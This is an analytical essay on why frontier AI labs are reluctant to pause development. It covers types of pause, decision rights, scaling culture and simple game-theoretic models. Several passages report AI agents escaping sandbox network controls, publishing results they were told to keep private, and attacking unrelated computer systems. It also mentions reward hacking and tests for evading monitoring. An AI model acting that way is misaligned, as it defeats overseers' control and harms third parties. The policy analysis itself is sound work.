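# Why frontier AI labs are reluctant to pause, and whether a lab could be built with different incentives

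## What a pause is and who in a lab decides on one

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Their leaders have said that the systems they build could become dangerous, and that the companies may have to stop building more capable ones for a time. In this debate, a pause is a deliberate halt to training, testing or releasing more capable models. Labs halted parts of their work several times in 2026, but much about how they hire, raise money, pay staff and govern themselves pushes them to continue.

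The term also has a related legal meaning. Under California's 2025 law on frontier models, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. A "large frontier developer" is a company with such a model and more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The computing threshold is fixed, while the highest capability rises every few months, so a company can far exceed the threshold and still be well behind the leaders.

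### From training to release

A lab creates a model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed.

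OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and deployment into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted access to everything outside them. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment is what most people call release. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

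Outsiders tend to forget the middle stage, when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), this stage sometimes lasts a long time, and one of the most valuable internal uses is research on the next model. By launch day, a model may have been helping to build its successor for months. Things can also go wrong at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from use after several incidents, in one of which the model got onto the internet and published test results it had been instructed to keep private. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such cases to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. California requires large developers to publish how they review their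 safeguards when they decide to use a model extensively in-house, as well as when they decide to release one.

### Four things a lab can stop

"Pause" can mean at least four different acts, and a lab that would readily agree to one of them may refuse another.

A *release pause* keeps a model from customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the model's release because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The lab gives up revenue for a while and risks a rival reaching customers first. It need not give up much else, because work on the next model can go on and staff can often keep using the one on hold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises the possibility that companies will have strong economic and strategic reasons to keep their most advanced future systems in-house permanently.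 A company in that position would lose very little from a release pause.

A *single-run pause* stops one training run or delays its start. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold that August while smaller runs went ahead, so that researchers could study the model's behaviour and check their safeguards first. A single-run pause hurts a lab more than a late launch does, because the run on hold is often the one that would produce the next product. OpenAI wrote that its tighter security standards, which held up many other workloads as well, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Still, the lab can move chips and researchers to other work, and its wider programme keeps going.

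A *training pause* stops all training of more capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI paused a single run after an AI agent in it, which should have had no live internet access, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network controls. Within days the company moved to a training pause, halting all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was repaired and tested the system again, as reported in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). During a training pause, a lab has no other large run to move its chips and researchers to, and rivals catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

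A *development pause* stops all work toward more capable models, including research on algorithms and data for the next run, while existing products stay on sale. No frontier lab has done this, but it has been proposed. In the discussion under Eli Tyre's online essay *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work), one participant described a halt to frontier capabilities work that leaves applications and sales alone. Another thought that work on narrow systems, such as those for protein folding or self-driving cars, could also continue. The lab would keep its income, but its share price would probably fall once it announced that it thought further scaling was irresponsible, especially if other companies did not follow, since investors seem to have paid partly for advances that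 have not happened yet. Labs have the most reason to resist this kind of pause because it threatens the growth on which the company's value rests, as well as its next product and its place in the race.

The ranking applies only to halts of similar length. A lab would probably rather stop all training for three days than keep its best product off the market for a year. How much a development pause would hurt a lab is also a guess, though a reasonable one, because no lab has carried one out.

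Some halts are narrower than any of these. In November 2026 Anthropic announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The rule does not restrict other uses of that model or the use of other models. *We're not ready*, an older forum essay, uses the term "partial pause" for halts with large gaps in them, such as a temporary ban on big training runs that leaves companies free to refine algorithms, add hardware and improve models after training. A lab under such a ban could truthfully announce a pause and go on making its systems more capable.

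### Alone or together, fixed or open-ended

A unilateral pause is one that a single lab makes while its rivals continue. OpenAI's halts in 2026 were all unilateral, and so was Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident.

A coordinated pause is one that several labs or countries make together, by agreement or by law. So far it has only been proposed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers commit to common limits on capability and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Amodei prefers a law under which public agencies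 or licensed outside testers could block training or release. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is whether the labs or the legislature decide. Both proposals respond to a worry OpenAI has voiced about its own September halt, that a lab slowing down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, in which two parties would both be better off if both held back, yet each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does.

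Pauses also vary in length. Some are fixed, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, while others last until the lab meets some condition, so nobody can give the end date in advance. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not proceed with the affected training runs for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than a set delay, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

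A lab can budget for a two-week pause, but it is much harder to tell investors and customers that the next model will arrive when the safety work is good enough. Somebody also has to judge when the work is good enough, and that may fall to the same people who want to restart.

### Who has to agree

Executives, directors, controlling owners and, in practice, key staff decide whether a lab pauses, because the lab needs their consent to continue or to stop.

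The research leads and the safety and security teams are closest to the work. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, an automated system pages these teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. People fairly low in the organisation can therefore stop a single activity for a short time.

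Senior leadership makes the larger decisions. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The company has been rewriting it since August. In the 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The executives who decide also answer for revenue and product plans, while the advisory group's whole task is to study the risk. The board's strongest power over the executives is usually its ability to replace the chief executive.

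The controlling owners, who hold enough votes to choose the directors, also have power over the board's decisions. OpenAI's controlling owner is a nonprofit foundation. The company it controls is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's executives and directors would also have a say in a long halt there.

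Staff have no formal vote, but they can leave, and a lab that loses its best researchers can neither train a leading model nor make much use of a pause. They can push for a pause or against one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement in which employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". During a long pause, researchers who wanted to keep building might leave for a start-up that would let them.

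The more a pause stops, the more of these people have to agree to it. A team on call can halt a run. A development pause would need the support of the chief executive, the board, the owners and much of the research staff, and a determined refusal from any of them might prevent it or cut it short. Continuing requires far less agreement, because the budget and schedule already provide for the next run, which goes ahead unless someone intervenes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. Independent evaluators, for instance, can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. The paper calls for every lab to say publicly who inside it can stop training or deployment, not just recommend a stop or ask for a delay.

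### Incentive, culture and momentum

Incentives, culture and momentum can each keep even a person with clear authority to stop from using it. An *incentive* is a gain or loss that a person expects from a choice. *Culture* is the set of shared habits that determines which choices people in an organisation discuss and regard as normal. *Momentum* is the combined effect of plans, contracts, pay and habits that makes continuing the default and stopping difficult. Incentives and culture add to momentum, but part of it comes from plans and contracts, which remain in place when the people change.

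Imagine that a lab's safety team takes the same alarming test result to three managers. Anna understands the result, but she owns shares that will be worth several million dollars more if the next model ships in the spring, and she knows what stopping would cost her. Bruno owns no shares, but in four years at the lab he has never heard a colleague propose stopping a run. When a test goes badly, people patch the problem and carry on, so he starts on a patch. Carla owns no shares either, and her team talks about stopping all the time. But the lab has promised customers the new model by June, and it must pay for its data centre whether or not it trains anything there.

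If Anna's pay no longer depended on the share price, her reason to continue would disappear. Changing Bruno's pay would not help him, because he needs colleagues who treat stopping as an ordinary option and have practised it. For Carla, the lab would have to write different contracts, because changing her pay would not help and a successor would inherit the same customers and bills.

Most real managers are probably some mixture of the three, which makes it hard to tell from outside why they are reluctant to pause. One participant in the discussion of *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* said that labs that pause will have a culture of scaling, deals ready to make them rich and powerful if they push on, and a psychological attachment to building very powerful systems. Attachment is a separate cause from those that Anna, Bruno and Carla illustrate, because it could survive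 a change of pay, colleagues and contracts. The participant concluded that such labs are a poor place for safety research, during a pause or at any other time. The reply was that Tyre's essay concerned a hypothetical lab whose founders had taken some care over the incentives of its decision-makers. That exchange raises the questions of what makes frontier labs reluctant to pause and which of those causes the people who set up or run a lab could design away.

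## Is the obstacle the lab itself or its rivals?

There are two main explanations for why frontier labs are reluctant to pause. The first is that people inside the labs are used to scaling, stand to gain from it and do not want to give it up. If so, an agreement among the companies would not produce a pause until somebody also changed the companies themselves. The second is that any lab might stop if its rivals did, but none wants to stop first. A lab in that position would keep racing even with a new board and a new pay scheme.

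### The argument about the lab

The exchange under Tyre's essay, which dates from about the start of 2026, grew out of a disagreement over who should do safety research once a pause has begun. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, one participant thought that the staff of frontier labs would be better placed than anyone else in the world. They have the talent and the experience, they have worked with the most capable models for a few months longer than outsiders, and they probably know things about those models that the lab keeps private. The objection was that this counts people's skills and leaves out their incentives. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

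1. By the time a pause is due, a frontier lab will have a culture of scaling, deals at hand that would make its people extremely rich and powerful if they carried on, and staff who are attached to building powerful systems.
2. The incentives that people are under, and have been under, affect how well they are suited to a job.
3. Safety research during a pause is a job in which these particular incentives do harm, since they favour findings that would let the lab start again.
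4. So a frontier lab is a much worse place for that research than many others, however able its staff.

The argument needs the third step, which the objector left unstated. The same steps also apply to the decision to pause, probably more strongly, because outsiders can repeat a researcher's experiment and find the mistake, whereas a decision to continue takes effect at once. Tyre seems to share the worry, since the essay would give that decision to people who own no shares in the company.

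The second premise is hard to deny, and the first describes today's large labs reasonably well. The weak point is the inference that a lab with worse incentives is a worse place for the work, because expertise might matter more. Others in the discussion argued that AI systems may be doing most of the research by then, and that the most capable ones would do it fastest. They also argued that methods developed on weaker models may fail on stronger ones, as if engineers had to make a modern airliner's jet engines more reliable after practising only on wartime propeller planes. One reply was that a method that needs a fresh check on every new model is not the durable solution a pause is meant to find. Another was that outsiders would soon get access to models as good as the lab's. Neither reply settles how much would be lost by moving the work elsewhere.

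The reply that Tyre had in mind a lab with different incentives rejects the first premise but relies on the second, since improving people's incentives would be pointless if incentives made no difference. The objector still thought the plan required one lab to do two very hard things: help bring about a pause, and then successfully turn all its resources to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The other side conceded that preparing for a pause might be enough work for one lab, but argued that researchers who had joined because of the danger would be unlikely to stop working when a six-month pause began. The objector suggested that many of these researchers should leave for organisations better suited to the problem.

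To reach the frontier, a lab has to raise billions of dollars, hire people who want to train the largest models and promise customers that better ones are coming. A lab that avoided all this might have excellent incentives but no frontier model. How far a founder can avoid the incentives against pausing therefore depends partly on how hard other labs are competing.

### The argument about rivals

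Lab employees gave the second explanation, pressure from rivals, in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 1,224 signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society may need more time, but each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace. A week later the petition had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer.

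The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Support was much lower among ordinary staff. thezvi quoted a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind combined.

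Signers also gave up little, because the petition called for tools that might be useful later and did not call for slowing down now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was modest or overwhelming. Even an employee with strong incentives to keep scaling could sign the petition sincerely. The petition is therefore good evidence that many senior people in the labs believe the explanation about rivals, but weaker evidence that the explanation is correct.

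Amodei went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since then, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei now expected that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

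The essay proposes three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei left the other two to the industry and to governments. The first step lets outsiders check Anthropic's conduct but does not in itself slow the company down, and the steps that would limit its speed depend on other parties. This division would be expected if rivals were the obstacle, but a lab that simply wanted to continue might well choose it too. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the proposal falls short of a training pause.

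The heads of three rival companies welcomed the essay, but they did not all support the same thing. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it with his earlier proposal for an industry-wide body to test models before release. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but the only pause he described was a pause on releases. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

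On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* said the pact relies on self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Anthropic later commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company that believes this has a reason beyond revenue to keep its lead, because falling behind would also mean losing influence over how safely anyone builds AI.

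### Is agreement really so hard?

Some months before the petition, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had questioned the whole explanation in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). Grace pointed out that the people supposedly trapped in the race include Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who are among the most powerful people in the world and say that AI puts humanity at risk. If these four talked and decided to pause together, Grace asked, would they really fail to persuade their colleagues or work out how to check on each other? They would also need the leader of China, but Grace asked what exactly made that impossible, and whether he would refuse to talk or wanted nothing they could offer.

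Events since then have partly supported Grace. By mid-September all four had publicly agreed that the pace was a problem, which sceptics of coordination might not have expected, but by early December they had not agreed on any limit. Some of the reasons lie outside the labs. Amodei noted that the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and one OpenAI employee who signed the petition cited antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Government support was uncertain. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not.

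Another possible reason lies within the lab. A chief executive may lose much of their power after telling investors and staff that the company will stop advancing. If so, the four chief executives are less free to make a deal than their wealth and fame suggest, and rivals are only part of what holds them back.

### A simple model of the decision

A small model helps to keep the two causes apart. Suppose that the decision-makers in a lab will pause only if

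rD > qV + C.

The left side is what they gain by pausing. *D* is the loss they themselves would feel in a disaster, which may be far smaller than the loss to the world, and *r* is how much the pause cuts the chance of that disaster. The right side is what they give up. *V* is the value they put on being in the lead, and *q* is the chance that pausing loses it. *C* covers the internal downsides of pausing, which they would face even if no rival gained, such as bills for idle data centres, disappointed customers, shares that had been priced for growth, and the discomfort of giving up work they love. The explanation about rivals is that *qV* is large, while the argument about the lab is that *C* is large.

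This example uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. Two labs, Alder and Birch, differ only in their internal cost, which is 5 for Alder and 40 for Birch. For both, *D* is 1,000 and *V* is 60. If either lab pauses alone, it cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points and has a 50% chance of losing its lead. If its rivals pause too, those figures become three percentage points and 10%.

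| Lab | What rivals do | Gain from pausing (*rD*) | Cost of pausing (*qV + C*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Continue | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.5 × 60 + 5 = 35 | Continues |
| Alder | Pause too | 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 | 0.1 × 60 + 5 = 11 | Pauses |
| Birch | Continue | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.5 × 60 + 40 = 70 | Continues |
| Birch | Pause too | 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 | 0.1 × 60 + 40 = 46 | Continues |

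An agreement lowers *q* because the rivals stop too. It may also raise *r*. A lab that pauses alone leaves the others free to build the same dangerous system, so it may give up its lead without reducing the danger, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn. But an agreement does not change *C*. Alder's leaders were waiting for their rivals, so they pause once the rivals do. Birch's leaders could say the same things in public, sign the same petition and still find, when the agreement arrived, that they did not want to pause.

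While everyone is racing, outsiders can't tell Alder and Birch apart, because both continue and both can truthfully blame the competition. Neither remedy is enough for Birch. Even if its owners reformed it until its internal cost was as low as Alder's, it would still continue as long as its rivals did, since 20 is less than 35.

Internal reform can matter without an agreement, however, if the danger grows. Suppose new test results convince both labs that pausing alone would cut the chance of disaster by four points instead of two. The gain is then 40, which exceeds Alder's cost of 35 but not Birch's cost of 70, so only Alder pauses. Similar reasoning may explain how labs could halt some work alone in 2026 while insisting that they could not afford to stop. A halt of a few days gives rivals little time to catch up and breaks few promises to customers, so both *q* and *C* are small.

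The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a lab would go ahead even when its rivals held back. In the table, Alder prefers to pause once its rivals do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the players mostly need confidence in each other. But the table leaves out the option of sprinting ahead while the others stand still. Alder comes out 19 units ahead by keeping the agreement (30 minus 11). If cheating would bring it more than that, Alder faces a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement would need inspectors or penalties to hold. Birch would rather everybody continued, so it faces no dilemma.

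The model simplifies a good deal. Agreement could reduce *C* somewhat, since investors would probably forgive an industry-wide halt more readily than a halt at one company. Researchers who leave for a rival add to *q*, while the anger of those who stay adds to *C*. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* treats both as reasons for labs never to start a pause. Even with full agreement, *r* may be smaller than people hope if chipmakers keep producing throughout the pause and the labs restart with far more computing power.

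### An older model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a better-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which covers only the rivals. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster equals its level of precaution. The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

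Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The team in second place can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions, and will do so if it prefers a riskier victory to the leader's safer one. To prevent this, the leader must keep its precaution level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest level it can choose is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take full precautions.

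In this model, enmity between teams and the presence of more teams can both raise the danger. So can information, since teams that know how close the race is have more reason to cut corners on safety. But the model treats each team as a single decision-maker, without staff, shareholders or contracts, so it leaves out *C*. It shows how a race could produce a disaster among labs that had no internal reason to hurry, but not that today's labs are like that. Enmity may also come partly from inside a lab, when people want the wealth or glory of winning for themselves.

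### How much would an agreement change?

An agreement lowers *q* only as far as each lab can trust the others to keep to it, and that trust requires something to measure. OpenAI made its most specific proposal on 30 November 2026. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. They also made the plainest case that rivals are the obstacle, citing the competitive harm from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards that would keep a careful lab from losing ground.

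They adopted Pachocki's suggestion of perplexity as the measure, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each step the model gives some probability *p* to the word or fragment that actually comes next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Labs usually track the average of −ln *p*, which they call the pre-training loss.

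Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the loss figures for successive Claude models, and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. The main reason, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A ban on losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that labs could manipulate the figure, and that a cap on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score. According to IT之家, Kaplan's alternatives include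 capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build its successor.

These objections affect *q*, because a lab that honours the limit may still lose its lead if a rival stays below the limit on paper while improving its models through other training. Suppose that an agreement with this gap lowers Alder's *q* only from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises *r* only to 2.5 points. Pausing then gains 25 and loses 29, so even Alder continues. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot verify, and that the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

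*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, ties the pause to a test result instead of a number agreed in advance. Under its plan, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause too. The lab that discovers a danger would therefore not be the only one slowed down by it. A lab like Birch would still have a reason to choose easy tests or to read a doubtful result as a pass, so the plan works better if somebody else does the testing.

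### When one cause hides behind the other

The model treats *q* and *C* as separate quantities, but the people who estimate *q* would also bear *C*. The forum essay *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* makes this charge against lab leaders who say they want coordination but insist it could never happen. It calls this "an awfully convenient belief" for people with billions of dollars and worldwide status at stake. The belief may still be true, but a leader's estimate of how ruthless the rivals are should carry less weight than an outsider's.

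By late 2026 Amodei and Altman were asking for coordination instead of dismissing it, so the original charge fits them less well. The more relevant question now is whether their companies are helping to create the conditions they say they are waiting for, and the evidence is mixed. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Both companies gave up something to make an agreement easier, though on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's account the same openness could intensify the race if no agreement follows. But Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had complained that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Audits that applied to every lab would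 help labs trust each other, so a company held back only by its rivals would have good reason to support them. OpenAI may have had other objections to those particular bills, but such resistance is easier to explain if part of the obstacle is inside the lab.

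## Scaling culture: what a lab hires for, rewards and treats as normal

One of the obstacles inside a lab started out as a research result. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Kaplan and Amodei published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how a model's loss falls as its developers use more data, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). When neither data nor model size holds it back, the loss *L* falls with computing power *C* roughly as

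L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held across a ten-million-fold range. Researchers could train a few small, cheap models, extend the trend line, and estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it.

Under the same formula, each gain takes more computing power than the one before. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. A lab that wants steady progress has to keep multiplying its hardware, which means ordering chips and buildings long before it knows what the current model can do. The formula also predicts only the loss, not which abilities or dangers will appear at a given point on the line.

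Scaling culture is the set of habits and rewards that make a larger or more capable model a lab's normal next step. According to Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, Pachocki traces it at OpenAI to about 2017, before the 2020 paper, when the company concluded that staying ahead would require ever more computing power and a focus on whatever research was easiest to scale. The people who left to found Anthropic shared the belief. Contrary Research quotes Amodei as saying that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better". Anthropic now has a Science of Scaling team, which runs experiments to reduce uncertainty before the company commits to a big training run. OpenAI's computing budget reflects the same belief. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in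 2026, three times the 2025 figure.

Key4biz objects that the industry describes a business strategy as if it were a law of nature, which draws attention away from who decided to accelerate and who pays for it. The criticism seems fair, because although more computing power does improve models, labs can still choose not to buy it.

### Who applies and who stays

In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's scaling team, advised anyone who thinks AGI is close to join a frontier lab because they will have more influence there than outside, adding that "sooner is better than later". Moskovitz also reported becoming more convinced since joining that AGI is coming. If that is typical, people who already believe in rapid progress when they join a lab grow more certain of it while working there.

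Labs also attract people who worry about the dangers of AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Amodei has long argued that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier. Someone who is frightened of AI and accepts this argument has a good reason to apply, while someone equally frightened who thinks nobody should be building these systems probably won't apply, or won't stay. A lab can therefore employ many people who worry about AI but few who would vote to stop building it.

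In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic had, Coxon said, but the company felt compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise get there first. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training and switched to safety research a week before leaving. Departures like this one remove a dissenter from the lab. However, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and may have done more for a slowdown than Coxon could have done by staying at Anthropic.

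Most Anthropic employees seem to expect very fast progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of staff expected Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027. Employees may be better informed than outsiders because they see unreleased models. They may also have joined because they already expected fast progress, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations. People with such high expectations can still disagree about a pause. Some may see serious harm in delaying new medicines, while others may want more time to prepare for such powerful AI.

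### What earns promotion and computing power

Labs do not publish how they decide on promotions, so the evidence on prestige is indirect. Moskovitz explained that a doctoral student can follow a question because it is interesting, while Anthropic considers whether the answer would be "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter". Experiments that pass this test go to the people who plan the largest runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as writing that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment research.

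Capability work is also easier to reward than accident prevention, even when no manager intends to favor it. An engineer who makes a training run 5% faster can put the number in a performance review, while a colleague who prevents an accident has no visible result to report.

Moskovitz would probably reply that safety and capability go together. Training models on human ratings of their answers began as safety research and later made chatbots useful. Safety researchers can gain prestige this way, but mainly for work that improves the product, and a finding that the next training run should wait doesn't improve anything the lab sells.

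Computing power is easier to measure than prestige. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, excluding what it used to serve customers. The estimate is deliberately low because work that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Business Times describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work.

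Nobody has established what the right share would be, so it is unclear whether six per cent is too low. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic pointed out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The figure also covers only one week, though it is still useful as a baseline. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the labs coordinate on pacing, which implies that its present allocation depends partly on competition between labs.

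OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over four years. Because the promise was based on what OpenAI had already secured, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Two years of such growth would make the total nine times as large, and the promised amount would then be about 2% of the new total, even if OpenAI had handed it all over at once.

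By most accounts, OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team had a public mandate and a company co-founder at its head, yet the chips it asked for still seem to have gone to work that led to the next product.

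### Deadlines and the burden of proof

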